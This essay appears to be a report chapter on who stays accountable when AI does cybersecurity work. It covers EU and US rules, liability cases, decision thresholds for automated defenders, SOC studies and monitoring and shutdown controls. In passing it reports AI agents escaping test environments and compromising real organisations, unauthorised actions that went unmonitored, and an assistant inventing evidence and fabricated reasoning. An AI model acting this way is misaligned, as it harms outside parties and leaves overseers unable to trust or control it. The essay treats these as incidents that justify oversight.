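Deciding what risk to accept is partly technical too. Suppose the hospital can either shut down its records system tonight to install the patch or wait three weeks for a quieter period. Let *p* be the chance that an attacker gets in during those three weeks, *L* the harm a break-in would cause, and *C* the extra harm of interrupting work tonight. Waiting is better if

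*pL* < *C*

If *p* is 2%, *L* is £3 million and *C* is £80,000, then *pL* is £60,000, which is less than *C*, so the hospital should wait. An AI may estimate *p* better than anyone on the staff. But *L* includes a value for the exposure of patients' private records, and data cannot settle what that value should be. If the board sets *L* at £6 million, *pL* is £120,000 and the hospital should install the patch tonight. An AI could learn the board's values from its past decisions and apply them consistently. The AI would then be making the decision in practice, but the board would have given it that authority and could withdraw it.

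Explaining a failure means reconstructing what happened and answering for it. An AI can search the logs and write a timeline, but its account of its own reasons is poor evidence. Happe, Cito and Wachter (2026), in *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security*, warn that a language model may invent reasoning to justify an action it has already taken. An investigator therefore needs records that the AI did not write, including which model version was running, what data it received and which commands it issued. A second AI could analyse those records, but answering a regulator's questions requires someone the regulator can punish for lying.

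A penalty has to fall on a legal person, meaning someone or something that can own property and be sued. Humans and companies are legal persons. AI systems currently are not, so a human or a company has to pay any fine for an AI's mistake. Only a human can go to prison or lose the right to manage a business. A legislature could give an AI legal status and a fund to compensate victims. That might help the victims, but it would add little deterrence, because the AI's developers and users are the people best placed to change its behaviour.

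### What four sets of rules require of people

The European Union (2022) adopted the NIS2 directive to improve security in important sectors such as energy and health. Article 20 requires management bodies, such as a company's board, to approve the organisation's cybersecurity measures and oversee how staff carry them out. National law must make it possible to hold these bodies liable for breaches of the rules. Their members must also take training in identifying risks and assessing how the organisation manages them. Each member state writes these duties into its own law, so the details of liability differ between countries.

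Under Article 32 of NIS2, anyone who may represent an "essential" organisation, take decisions for it or control it must have the power to make it comply, and member states must be able to hold that person liable for failing to do so. If the organisation ignores a regulator's orders and then misses a further deadline, the regulator can seek to ban its chief executive from management functions there until the organisation has done what the regulator required. Fines fall on the organisation, and each country must set the maximum at no less than €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

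The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) applies directly to banks, insurers and other financial firms. Article 5 gives the management body "ultimate responsibility" for technology risk. Its members must decide how much of that risk the firm will tolerate, approve the budget and recovery plans, and keep their own knowledge up to date. Florence School of Banking and Finance's *Digital operational resilience starts at the top* calls this a deep change, though not an entirely new responsibility. Under Article 50, regulators can impose penalties on members of the management body and other individuals responsible under national law.

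Under DORA, a firm may have another company check its compliance and report its incidents to the regulator, but the firm remains fully responsible for both tasks. The act also allows automated mechanisms that isolate machines during an attack, so it doesn't require a person to approve every defensive action.

New York's rule depends more on signatures. Section 500.17 of the *2023 DFS Cybersecurity Regulation* (2023) applies to banks, insurers and other financial firms regulated by the state's Department of Financial Services (NYDFS). By 15 April each year, a firm must either certify that it materially complied with the rule in the previous calendar year or acknowledge that it did not. An acknowledgement must list the sections the firm breached and say when it will fix the problems or confirm that it has. The firm's highest-ranking executive and its chief information security officer (CISO),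 who runs its security programme, must both sign. A certification must be based on enough documentation to demonstrate compliance, and the firm must keep the supporting records for five years. The 2026 certification was the first to cover every amendment phased in since November 2023, according to the *NYDFS Refresher Series*, a guide by the law firm Cooley.

Section 500.4 of NYDFS's *New York Codes, Rules and Regulations* allows a firm's CISO to be employed by an affiliate or outside provider. Some small firms, including those with fewer than 20 employees and contractors, don't need a CISO, but the senior officer responsible for security must sign instead.

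US federal agencies follow NIST's guidance in Special Publication 800-37. Before an agency runs a system, a senior official called the authorising official reviews the evidence about its security and decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Other staff can do the assessment, and NIST encourages agencies to automate it. A designated representative can take over almost all of the authorising official's duties, but can't accept the risk or sign that decision. Only government personnel can serve as authorising officials.

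These texts differ in how firmly they require a human. In the table, "assumes" means the wording makes little sense when applied to a machine but doesn't expressly exclude one.

| Rule | Wording that bears on the question | Demands or assumes a human |
|---|---|---|
| NIS2, Article 20 | Members of management bodies must take training | Assumes |
| NIS2, Article 32 | States must be able to hold "natural persons" liable | Demands |
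| DORA, Article 5 | Members must maintain "knowledge and skills" | Assumes |
| New York, section 500.17 | The rule defines a CISO as a qualified individual, and the other signatory is the top executive | Demands for the CISO, assumes for the executive |
| NIST SP 800-37 | Only government personnel may be authorising officials | Demands |

Company law closes some of the gaps, because a director generally must be a legal person and in many countries must be human. But none of these provisions requires a human to find the flaws, write the patches or draft the documents that the signatory reads.

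### How the Sullivan and Brown cases ended

Two American cases have made security chiefs worry about personal liability. Joe Sullivan was Uber's chief security officer in 2016, when hackers took data on about 57 million riders and drivers. The Federal Trade Commission was already investigating Uber over an earlier breach, and Sullivan had testified to the commission ten days before he learned of the new one. His team paid the hackers $100,000 through Uber's bug bounty programme and had them sign agreements that falsely said they had taken no data. Uber did not tell the commission about the new breach until a year later, under new management.

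In October 2022 a jury convicted Sullivan of obstructing the commission's investigation and of concealing a felony. Prosecutors asked for 15 months in prison, but the judge sentenced him to three years' probation, a $50,000 fine and 200 hours of community service. A federal appeals court upheld the conviction in March 2025, rejecting his argument that the agreements had made the hackers' access lawful after the fact.

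Tim Brown ran security at SolarWinds, a software company whose updates Russian intelligence used to get into customers' networks in 2020. In October 2023 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) sued him and the company for fraud, alleging that they had misled investors about the company's security. In July 2024 a judge dismissed most of the claims but let the SEC proceed over a statement about security practices on the company's website, a statement the SEC said Brown knew was false. The SEC permanently dropped the rest of the case in November 2025. Brown paid no penalty, but the case had lasted two years.

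A jury convicted Sullivan for what he hid, and the claim that survived longest against Brown concerned what the company had told the public. Both security chiefs faced personal consequences over how they explained their companies' security, not simply for failing to stop an attack. Explaining security remains a human job when companies hand the technical work to AI.

Both cases depended on what the defendant knew, or allegedly knew. A CISO who honestly signs a false certification because an AI produced convincing but wrong evidence would be in a very different position from Sullivan. Liability for knowing deception therefore gives executives a good reason to be truthful but a much weaker reason to check an AI's work. NIS2 could give them a stronger reason to check, because it requires liability for failing in the duty to ensure compliance, and Article 32 doesn't limit this to deliberate breaches.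 Its strength will depend on national law and on whether regulators use it.

### Who decided what in the lattice cryptography case

A recent case in cryptography shows how doing the work can be separate from making the decision. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic published four papers with results found by an internal Claude model. They concern lattice cryptography, a family of encryption methods designed to resist quantum computers. One paper describes a new attack, while the other three support the security of some lattice systems. Two US standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, are based on lattices, so a practical attack on them would affect many organisations.

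The Record, a cybersecurity news outlet, reported in December 2026 that software had checked the proofs, so their correctness is not in doubt. Someone still has to determine whether the results apply to the encryption hospitals and banks use.

The main result is a quantum algorithm that solves certain lattice problems in "quasi-polynomial" time, a term that covers a huge range of speeds. For example, an algorithm that needs 2 to the power of (log₂ *n*)^*k* steps to solve a problem of size *n* is quasi-polynomial. If *n* is 1,024 and *k* is 2, it needs 2¹⁰⁰ steps, which is below the 2¹²⁸ that designers commonly treat as a minimum for security. If *k* is 3, it needs 2¹⁰⁰⁰ steps, which no computer could carry out. These are not the figures for Anthropic's attack, but they show why a correct proof can leave the practical danger unclear.

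A panel of cryptographers, the Cryptography Incident Review Group, assessed that danger in its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* and found that the attack does not break either standard. The panel expected the attack to improve and advised organisations to continue moving to encryption that resists quantum computers. On 3 December, NIST said in its *Statement on Implications of Recent Research on Cryptographic Security* that it had assessed the results and remained confident in its standards.

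The panel's work was mostly technical, and a later model might do it as well or better. The case is only weak evidence that the work needed people, since showing that would require a comparison with an AI given the same question. NIST also had to make value judgments about how large a safety margin is enough for data that must stay secret for decades, and whether a larger one would justify the cost of replacing the standards. An AI could give good advice on this, but organisations adopt the standards partly because NIST has the authority to set them, and better predictions wouldn't give an AI that authority.

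The person or body that decides also does not always bear the loss. If NIST is wrong, most of the loss will fall on the organisations that use its standards and on the people whose data they hold, because US law largely protects agencies from lawsuits over policy judgments. NIST answers for its decision mainly by giving reasons that Congress and other cryptographers can challenge. So a decision-maker can be usefully accountable without facing much of a penalty.

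### One signature or a whole profession

Even where the law requires a human, that person may do little more than sign. The number of jobs this requirement preserves depends on how many decisions need a signature and how carefully the signatory examines each one. If the hospital's risk owner accepts 400 unpatched flaws a year and each review takes two hours, the reviews take 800 hours, or about half of a full-time job. If AI finds ten times as many flaws and the hospital can patch no more than before, the reviews take at least 8,000 hours, or about five full-time jobs.

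A hospital is unlikely to hire five people for this. It would be much cheaper for the risk owner to approve one general rule that covers thousands of decisions. For example, the rule might let the AI delay any patch by up to 14 days on systems that hold no patient data. DORA already expects boards to do something similar by setting the firm's risk tolerance in advance. The risk owner's job would then be to set the limits and check whether the AI keeps to them.

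Judging whether an AI's work is sound takes expertise, which is the best argument that humans will do more than sign off on it. An executive who relies on one AI both to do the work and to show that it is sound has no independent reason to sign. DORA requires most financial firms to keep risk control and internal audit separate, and to use auditors with expertise in technology risk. Selected firms must also undergo an advanced penetration test of their live systems, normally at least every three years. The testers must have suitable expertise, hold a certification or follow a formal code of conduct, and carry insurance against their own misconduct and negligence. The largest banks must use outside testers.

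Some evidence suggests that rules like these affect hiring. SC Media's *AI-related job cuts mostly hit entry-level roles, as AI skills become essential* (2026) reports on a survey of more than 900 security leaders and human resources staff by the SANS Institute, which sells security training. The share of organisations that said regulation had affected their hiring rose from 40% in 2025 to 95% in 2026, and the share that needed more specialists rose from 23% to 53%. But SANS's chief executive, James Lyne, said compliance was making teams add "skills, not necessarily headcount". The jump from 40% to 95% in one year is so large that it may partly reflect a change in the question or in who answered it.

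AI could also do much of this checking. A testing company could hold the insurance and employ a few certified people while its agents do nearly all of the testing, and a second AI from a different supplier could audit the first. People would still have to choose the auditor, decide what it examines and settle disagreements between the two systems. Accountability therefore gives an organisation reason to keep a small group of experts to support the person who signs off, but little reason to keep people doing the work that the group checks.

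### A person who is there to take the blame

Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist, describes a worse outcome in her 2019 paper *Moral Crumple Zones*. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, a person with little control over an automated system absorbs the blame when it fails, which protects the system and the company behind it. One of Elish's examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A light on the control panel showed only that the system had sent a valve the signal to close, but the operators thought it meant the valve had closed. The valve was stuck open, and early accounts put much of the blame on the operators.

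The law can have the same effect. In 2018, one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed Elaine Herzberg, a pedestrian in Arizona. Prosecutors decided not to charge the company. The safety driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. She was partly to blame, because she had been watching a video on her phone. But federal investigators also faulted Uber for doing too little to keep its drivers attentive, and people find it hard to stay alert while watching a machine that rarely fails.

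A security analyst who approves 200 AI recommendations in an eight-hour shift has less than two and a half minutes to review each one. If one of those recommendations takes a hospital ward's systems offline, the analyst will be on record as having approved it.

ISC2's *Rethinking AI's Impact on Cybersecurity Roles* (2026), mentioned earlier, gives some idea of how common this could be. In May 2026, ISC2 surveyed 856 security professionals who use AI at work. Half said their organisation holds human decision-makers accountable for bad AI advice, 21% said it depends on how serious the problem is, 10% said accountability is ambiguous, and 8% said nobody clearly owns the outcome. The remaining 11% or so had not seen AI advice go wrong. Among those who had, about 56% said human decision-makers are held accountable.

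In the same survey, 24% said their employer often or very often expects them to act on AI output without fully understanding how the AI produced it, and another 40% said this happens sometimes. These are the conditions for a moral crumple zone, but ISC2 does not report how many of those 24% would also take the blame, so we can't tell how many people are in one. It is also unclear whether "human decision-makers" means the executive who bought the AI or the analyst who followed its advice.

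Many organisations would also struggle to explain what went wrong. In a paper for its members, ISC2 (2026) says almost no one in one group of professionals could honestly claim to have fully documented and defensible processes for automated decisions. ISACA (2026), a professional body for auditors and security staff, polled more than 3,400 people and found uncertainty about who is accountable for AI systems.

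Defenders of personal accountability reply that it gives people a reason to demand control. A CISO who must sign New York's certification can refuse until the firm fixes its logging. The rule helps by letting the CISO sign an acknowledgment of noncompliance instead. NIS2 addresses Elish's problem more directly by requiring that the people it makes liable have the power to ensure compliance.

This reply works fairly well for executives, who control budgets and can switch a system off, but badly for a junior analyst, who may have to choose between approving the AI's advice and falling behind. An organisation should therefore hold someone accountable only if that person can get the relevant information in time, understand it and change the outcome. It can test this by picking several recent decisions at random and asking the accountable person to explain them. It should also check whether that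 person has ever refused a recommendation, and what happened next. If they have never refused one, they may have had no real choice, though it's also possible that the AI was very good.

### Moving liability to vendors and insurers

Laws that require a human can change. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (January 2026) would amend NIS2 to simplify it. Enforcement can also change while the law stays the same, as it did when the SEC dropped its case against Brown.

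A legislature could make AI vendors pay when their products fail. Vendors know more about their security tools than a hospital does, and they can correct a fault for every customer at once. The EU's 2024 product liability directive goes partway towards this. It treats software, including AI, as a product, and member states have until 9 December 2026 to write it into national law. People harmed by a defective product can claim compensation without proving that the manufacturer was careless. But the directive covers harm to individuals, such as injury or the destruction of personal data, so a hospital could not use it to recover the cost of a week offline.

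Blaming the vendor can also be difficult. Happe and colleagues, who write about AI agents that carry out penetration tests, imagine a toolmaker whose safeguards are sufficient until a model provider upgrades the underlying model and the new version gets around them. They argue that the case for blaming the toolmaker is weak if nobody could reasonably have foreseen this. They also discuss a contrasting theory by the philosopher Luciano Floridi, which by default assigns full responsibility to everyone whose actions contributed to the harm, whatever they intended.

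Happe and colleagues draw on the law governing people who act through agents to explain the user's responsibility. Whoever delegates a task remains responsible for the foreseeable consequences, provided that the model and the tool contained nothing malicious. On this view, a hospital that lets an AI test its network can't pass all of the blame to the vendor if the AI damages a neighbouring clinic's systems. Similar accidents have happened during tests of hacking ability, when agents from both OpenAI and Anthropic broke out of their test environments and compromised other organisations' systems. According to Reuters, Bloomberg reported on 4 December 2026 that the European Commission plans to open formal investigations of both companies. Responsibility is simpler to assign in those cases than in the hospital's, because each company had both built the model and run the test.

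Insurance can also shift the cost of failures, and it could weaken the case for human approval. An insurer that covers a hospital's losses will set conditions. If its claims data showed that hospitals where a person approves the AI's decisions suffer just as many losses as hospitals where no one does, the insurer would have no reason to require that approval.

However, insurers depend on their customers not all suffering losses at once. If 2,000 hospitals each have a 1% chance a year of a £3 million loss, their expected losses total £60 million a year. If the losses are independent, a year with even twice that total would be extremely rare. If every hospital relies on the same AI and they all fail together once a century, the expected total is the same, but the bad year costs £6 billion. An insurer would have to hold far more money in reserve, charge more or exclude such failures from its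 cover. A vendor that accepted liability for all 2,000 hospitals would face the same problem and might go bankrupt, leaving the hospitals with the loss.

Financial liability is the easiest part of accountability to transfer. If the vendor or insurer that takes it on also decided which risks to accept, it would tend to count only the harms it has to pay for. A patient whose records leak may be embarrassed or stop confiding in doctors, but may never make a claim. The hospital's board has a duty to consider that patient, so it has good reason to keep deciding how much risk to accept, even when another company pays for the losses.

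## Setting limits on automated defenders and supervising them

A board can let an AI act on its behalf, but it has to set the AI's limits before an attack begins. These limits matter most for an automated defender, an AI system that can change live systems to stop an attack, for example by isolating a machine. It can block an intruder within seconds, but it can disconnect a hospital ward just as quickly in response to a false alarm.

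### From signal to action

An automated defender starts with records of what machines, users and networks are doing. Detectors compare these records with known attacks and with normal behaviour, and raise an alert when something looks suspicious enough. The defender then enriches the alert by looking up facts that help explain it, such as who owns a laptop and whether anyone has reported the address it contacted. It links related alerts, estimates how likely an attack is, and picks a response from a list its owner has approved. Finally, it carries out the response or asks a person for permission, records what it did, and checks whether the suspicious activity has stopped.

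Enrichment matters because a single alert is usually weak evidence. Suppose, as in the earlier example, there are a hundred false alarms for every real attack. The defender then finds something 900 times as likely during an attack as at other times, such as a laptop sending patient records to a server that criminals use. The odds of an attack rise from 1:100 to 9:1, a probability of 90%.

Adding detectors catches more attacks but also raises more false alarms. *Toward Responsible AI-Augmented Cyber Defense* (Aljumaily, Abed and Alseelawi, 2026) simulates three detectors that watch a network, its individual machines and its industrial equipment. Each flags 5% of harmless events. One detector catches 61.6% of attacks. All three together catch 95.2%, but they also flag 14.3% of harmless events (1 − 0.95³). The simulation uses illustrative numbers and assumes that the detectors fail independently.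 In practice, an attacker who evades one may find it easier to evade the others.

### Degrees of autonomy

An organisation can supervise each action an automated defender takes in one of three ways. With a human in the loop, a person must approve the action before it happens. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can stop or reverse it. In the third, nobody watches at the time, though someone may read the records later. The same defender can work under all three, depending on the action.

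Microsoft's *Applying security fundamentals to AI* (2026) suggests thinking of an AI as a very new, very junior colleague. A manager would decide when that colleague should stop and check, and how they should show they were on track. The comparison helps set limits, even though an AI may be far better than a junior analyst at reading logs.

The table lists five common actions in rough order of the harm they do if the alarm is false. The last column is a judgement about where to start.

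| Action | Harm if the alarm is false | Time to undo | Starting point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enrich an alert | Wasted computing time | None | No human |
| Block an address | Staff lose access to a website or supplier | Minutes | Human on the loop |
| Disable an account | Someone can't work | Minutes, once they complain | Human on the loop for most staff |
| Isolate a machine | Everything that depends on the machine stops | Minutes for a laptop, perhaps hours for a server | Depends on the machine |
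| Shut down a plant | Production stops and equipment may suffer damage | Days | Human in the loop |

This order has exceptions. Blocking the address of the company that hosts a hospital's patient records would do far more harm than isolating a receptionist's laptop. Disabling a surgeon's account during an operation could also be dangerous. So the limits need to name particular systems and people as well as types of action.

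### When to act without waiting

A simple rule can replace some of this judgement. Let *p* be the probability that an attack is real, *D* the harm a real attack does while the defender waits for approval, and *W* the harm of acting on a false alarm. Assume for now that the reviewer always makes the right decision.

If the defender acts at once, it does harm only when the alarm is false, so the expected loss is (1 − *p*)*W*. If it waits, it loses only when the attack is real, so the expected loss is *pD*. Acting at once is better when (1 − *p*)*W* is less than *pD*, which rearranges to

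*p* > *W* / (*W* + *D*)

Suppose *p* is 0.9 and *D* is $100,000. The rule gives different answers for an office laptop and a hospital system:

| | Office laptop | Hospital system |
|---|---|---|
| Harm of wrongly isolating it (*W*) | $50,000 | $2 million |
| Threshold for acting at once | 0.33 | 0.95 |
| Expected loss from acting at once | $5,000 | $200,000 |
| Expected loss from waiting | $90,000 | $90,000 |
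| Better choice | Isolate it | Ask first |

The defender's confidence level is the same in both cases. It should refer the decision about the hospital system to a person only because a mistake there would do 40 times as much harm.

The threshold for acting without asking also depends on the harm from waiting. If wrongly shutting down a chemical plant costs $20 million and waiting costs $100,000, the threshold is 0.995, so the defender should almost always ask. But if waiting could let an attacker cause a $200 million explosion, the threshold falls to 0.09. Many plants already have safety systems that stop equipment without asking anyone when pressure or temperature gets too high, because their designers judged that a needless shutdown would do much less harm than a late one.

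Putting a human on the loop can lower *W*. Suppose the $2 million estimate assumes the hospital system stays offline for four hours and the harm builds up evenly. A supervisor who notices the mistake and reconnects the system after ten minutes reduces the harm to about $83,000. The threshold drops to 0.45, and the defender should act at once. This works only if someone is watching and most of the harm would come after the system is reconnected. If a surgeon loses access to a scan at a critical moment, reconnecting the system ten minutes later may not help.

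A milder response can also reduce the harm from a mistake. The defender could disconnect the hospital system from the internet but leave it running inside the building, then ask a person whether to isolate it completely. Disconnecting it would stop an attacker from sending records out, but might not stop a destructive program the attacker had already planted.

The rule depends on an accurate estimate of *p*. A defender that reports 97% when the true figure is 90% would isolate the hospital system when it should have asked. Staff can check for this by grouping past alerts by their reported probability and counting the real attacks in each group. If only 90 of 100 alerts rated at 97% were real, the defender is overconfident, and its owner should correct its estimates before giving it more freedom.

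### When the reviewer makes mistakes

Real reviewers miss some attacks and approve some unnecessary actions. Let *d* be the share of real attacks that the reviewer recognises and *f* the share of false alarms for which the reviewer wrongly approves the action. Let *L* be the total loss if the reviewer dismisses a real attack and it continues. The expected loss from asking is now

*p*[*dD* + (1 − *d*)*L*] + (1 − *p*)*fW*

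The first part covers real attacks, which the reviewer either stops after a delay or misses. The second covers false alarms on which the reviewer acts. Comparing this with (1 − *p*)*W*, the loss from acting at once, gives a new threshold:

*p* > (1 − *f*)*W* / [(1 − *f*)*W* + *dD* + (1 − *d*)*L*]

With a perfect reviewer, *d* is 1, *f* is 0, and this becomes the original rule.

Suppose the hospital's reviewer recognises 90% of real attacks and wrongly approves action on 5% of false alarms, the rates Aljumaily and colleagues use. If a missed attack costs $3 million, the threshold for the hospital system falls from 0.95 to 0.83. At *p* = 0.9, the expected loss is $361,000 for asking and $200,000 for acting at once. Acting at once is now the better choice because the reviewer's missed attacks cost more on average than the defender's unnecessary shutdowns. In this example, asking is worthwhile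 only if the reviewer recognises more than about 96% of real attacks.

The defender can also leave the system alone and keep watching, at an expected loss of *pL*. With the same reviewer, this choice has the lowest expected loss when *p* is below about 4%, because a person asked about so many false alarms would sometimes shut the system down unnecessarily. Acting at once is best above about 83%, and asking is best in between, so human review is most valuable for uncertain cases.

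Aljumaily and colleagues similarly conclude that it is best for people to review some alerts but not all of them. In their September 2026 model, people review a random share of the alerts and the system acts on the rest automatically. As the reviewed share rises from 12% to 100%, the chance that a harmless event leads to action falls from 12.6% to 0.7%. However, the share of attacks that the system detects and acts on also falls, from 97.1% to 88.5%, because the reviewers dismiss a tenth of the real attacks they see.

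Their results show a trade-off, but under their equations the cheapest policy is to review either every alert or none, because each extra alert that people review has the same average effect. If attacks make up 2% of events, as in their simulation, and reviewers' pay is left out, reviewing every alert is cheaper when a missed attack costs less than roughly 70 times as much as a false alarm, and reviewing none is cheaper above that ratio.

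A middle level can be best if the defender sends people the uncertain alerts first, or if reviewers become less accurate as their workload grows. Aljumaily and colleagues mention both as possible extensions of the model. They also assume that automatic responses always work. If some fail and a reviewer would notice, review is worth more than it is in the model.

An organisation can estimate *d* and *f* by mixing past incidents whose outcomes it knows into its reviewers' normal work. It can also track how often their overrides turn out to be right, as described earlier. Without those numbers, it can't tell whether asking a person makes the hospital safer.

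### How much freedom security staff allow

There is little evidence from working security operations centres (SOCs). Ndichu and colleagues reviewed 87 core studies of AI for screening alerts and found that few had tested their systems in production or in the field.

*It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Irving and colleagues, 2026) is one of the most detailed field studies. Two researchers worked as analysts in a university's SOC during a 14-month project and built an AI assistant for the SOC. The assistant looks up evidence about an alert and drafts a report with a verdict and a recommended action. It can read the SOC's systems but can't change them. During the last four months, six experienced analysts used it on 108 tickets, each a record of an alert that someone has to resolve.

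The analysts kept some or all of the assistant's text in 91% of the tickets, but agreed with its verdict in only 67% and kept its recommended action in 69%. In the 34 tickets where they rejected the action, they recommended doing nothing instead, in two cases because someone had already acted. They never added an action or made one stronger. These analysts were willing to let AI gather evidence and write, but they often disagreed with it about what to do.

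Some of the disagreement arose because the analysts had local knowledge that the assistant lacked. The assistant called 40 alerts uncertain, and analysts closed 26 of them as harmless. Fifteen of the 26 were triggered by a service that makes a private computer reachable from the internet. The analysts knew that students often set this up on their own devices, but the assistant had no way to look that up. The university could give it this information, so this may not be a lasting reason to keep a person involved.

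In seven tickets, the assistant reported an attack but the analyst found none. Banstola and colleagues considered only one of these a clear AI error and thought either verdict was reasonable in the other six. In another ticket, the assistant invented a suspicious web address that appeared nowhere in the evidence. The analyst discovered this only by asking where the address had come from.

Analysts used the assistant much more once they could check its work quickly. At first it described its findings, and analysts hardly used it. Use began to rise after the researchers added screenshots of the original sources, and in the last four weeks analysts used it on 47.9% of the SOC's tickets. The researchers also improved the format of its reports during this period, so the screenshots may not explain the whole increase. The three heaviest users estimated that it saved them 30% to 50% of their time.

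The study doesn't establish whether the analysts or the assistant were right more often. The analysts had seen the assistant's answer before giving their own, they chose which tickets to use it on, and nobody independently rechecked the results. The assistant also ran mainly on a small model inside the university, so analysts might agree more often with a leading model.

Other studies suggest that this caution is common. Banstola and colleagues describe an earlier study by Singh and others of 3,090 questions that 45 SOC analysts asked AI models over ten months. The analysts mostly wanted help interpreting data and improving their writing, and they made the decisions themselves.

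*Like a Hammer, It Can Build, It Can Break* (Nath, Huang and colleagues, 2026) examines 892 posts from Reddit security forums, written between December 2022 and September 2025. Of the 325 posts that described uses of AI, 139 concerned sorting alerts and responding to incidents, but only five described AI responding without approval. In one, a self-described CISO said the organisation's system isolated machines and disabled suspicious accounts by itself. Of the 47 opinions about AI's ability to work independently, 41 were negative.

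Experiences also varied widely. One analyst reported that AI had cut the average time to sort an alert from about 45 minutes to under two. Another said that correcting the AI took nearly four times as much effort as handling incidents. Forum users aren't a representative sample, and Nath and colleagues couldn't verify who they were. The posts predate the strongest current models, so they are better evidence of why people withheld control from AI than of whether people should still withhold it.

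### The Hugging Face intrusion

A real attack in July 2026 gives a better idea of how people and AI can divide the work under pressure. AI agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for developers. OpenAI later announced that the agents were its own models, which it had been testing for hacking ability. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) dates the attack to 9–13 July.

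AI was the first to detect the intrusion at Hugging Face. According to the company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), it used a language model to sort security signals, and the links between those signals revealed the attack. But the people on duty didn't respond quickly enough. Kaspersky's *Lessons from the Hugging Face breach caused by OpenAI agents* reports that the detection system failed to get their attention and that staff had overlooked days of blocked attack attempts. The attacking agents gained administrator access within 13 hours.

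During the team's investigation, AI agents analysed more than 17,000 recorded events. They reconstructed the timeline, identified which passwords and keys the attacker had touched, and separated real damage from false trails. Hugging Face says this took hours instead of the usual days. In its disclosure, the company describes the containment work as the team's own. The team closed the flaws, removed the attacker, replaced the affected credentials and rebuilt the compromised machines. It also brought in outside forensic specialists and reported the attack to law enforcement.

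Rob T. Lee, who co-wrote a post-mortem of the incident for security chiefs, says in a SANS post that the team rebuilt about a third of its infrastructure from clean copies. The attacking agents had left test code that investigators couldn't distinguish from real malicious software. Rebuilding was expensive, but it was safer than trusting a person or an AI to judge which files were harmless.

Forlini reports that the team's first choice of AI, Anthropic's Opus and Fable models, refused much of the forensic work during the response because their safeguards couldn't distinguish investigators from attackers. The team switched to GLM-5.2, which it could run on its own machines, and this also kept the stolen credentials and attack data inside the company. Hugging Face now advises defenders to test a model they can run themselves before they need it. Organisations that rely on an outside AI service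 for defence need to know whether it will still do the work during a real attack.

### Whether approval is now too slow

The first argument against requiring human approval is that attacks move too fast. The Hugging Face intrusion produced more than 17,000 events in about four days, or about one every 20 seconds, and no team could approve a separate response to each. Most of the attacking agents' attempts failed, but the agents could immediately try something else. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest takeover of AISI's simulated company took just over five hours, less than a normal night shift.

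Delay can also do far more harm than it did at Hugging Face. Forlini reports that the agents issued every destructive command to the company's cloud systems in a mode that only simulates the result. A criminal trying to encrypt a hospital's records would have no reason to be so careful. *D* would then be much larger, and the threshold for acting at once would be lower.

But the main problem in the Hugging Face attack was that the company's alert didn't reach someone who would act on it. The attack doesn't show that approval was too slow, because the agents took up to 13 hours to gain administrator access, and a person who answered an alert within 15 minutes would have used about 2% of that time. The company has since changed its system so that a serious alert pages a responder within minutes on any day of the week. Kaspersky recommends testing how quickly staff respond at night and at weekends.

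Human approval still makes sense for a few serious decisions, provided someone is available to make them, but much less for thousands of minor ones. A hospital could let its automated defender block addresses and isolate ordinary laptops immediately, which would slow an attacker while a person decided whether to disconnect the records system.

### The case against full autonomy

Attackers can exploit a defender that acts without supervision. Someone who learns what makes it isolate a machine can create a false alarm and shut down a hospital's systems without breaking into them. This also makes estimates of *p* based on past alerts less reliable, because those alerts may have included few deliberate attempts to fool the defender.

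An automated defender can also repeat one mistake on thousands of machines. In July 2024, a faulty update to CrowdStrike's security software crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, including some in hospitals. That failure, which AI didn't cause, shows how much damage trusted security software can do when it has access to so many machines.

A defender that applies the simple threshold rule to one machine at a time can miss this danger. In the earlier example, wrongly isolating one laptop costs $50,000. If the same false signal appears on 2,000 laptops, isolating them all costs $100 million. The defender should treat those alerts as one decision about 2,000 machines, because it will probably make the same error on all of them.

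A cap on how many machines an automated defender can isolate without approval can limit the damage from a faulty one. Suppose a faulty defender isolates ten laptops a minute and a supervisor needs 15 minutes to notice and stop it. It will isolate 150 laptops, at a cost of $7.5 million. If it must ask for approval after the first 20, the cost is $1 million. But the cap could be disastrous during a real attack that spreads to hundreds of machines in minutes. A hospital could handle this by giving the person on call authority to lift the cap immediately.

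WeLiveSecurity argues that autonomous hacking makes human oversight more important. That is true of some decisions, such as setting limits and handling unfamiliar attacks, but it doesn't mean a person should approve each automated response. Supervisors who only watch may lose the skill they need to take over.

### Keeping the ability to stop it

Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, argues that companies should treat advanced AI models like powerful insiders who might make mistakes or come under an attacker's control. One of his seven rules for running models inside companies is that an authorised person must always be able to stop a model mid-task (Constantin, 2026, *Nadella wants an emergency brake for AI models that may be compromised*). He also wants records that nobody can alter, independent audits, and disclosure of security failures (Free Press Journal, *'Assume AI Models Are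 Compromised'*).

This position still allows a company to let its AI defender isolate laptops without approval, as long as someone can stop it. The argument is especially strong for automated defenders because they need permission to disable accounts and disconnect machines. An attacker who controlled one would already have many of the powers that attackers normally must steal.

The ability to stop a system is of little use if nobody knows it is misbehaving. AISI's *Incident Report* describes a cyber test in July 2026 in which agents took unauthorised actions against real people and organisations over several days before general security monitoring raised an alert. Staff then stopped every run within an hour. Ciaran Martin, the founding head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, said of this and test incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta that "the common failure was that they weren't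 being monitored", as quoted in Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*.

A supervisor therefore needs a live view of what the defender is doing, with alarms for unusual behaviour such as a sudden rise in the number of machines it isolates. A second AI can watch for this, but it should run separately from the defender and be unable to change the defender's records. In their post-mortem, Lee and co-authors recommend that every AI agent have a named human owner and that someone have authority in advance to shut it down. Otherwise, staff may lose time looking for a manager willing to make the decision.

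Operators should also be able to stop an automated defender without relying on it to obey. It may not follow an instruction to stop if an attacker controls it or it has misunderstood its task. Cancelling the credentials that let it change other systems is more reliable, as long as the defender can't access the control that cancels them.

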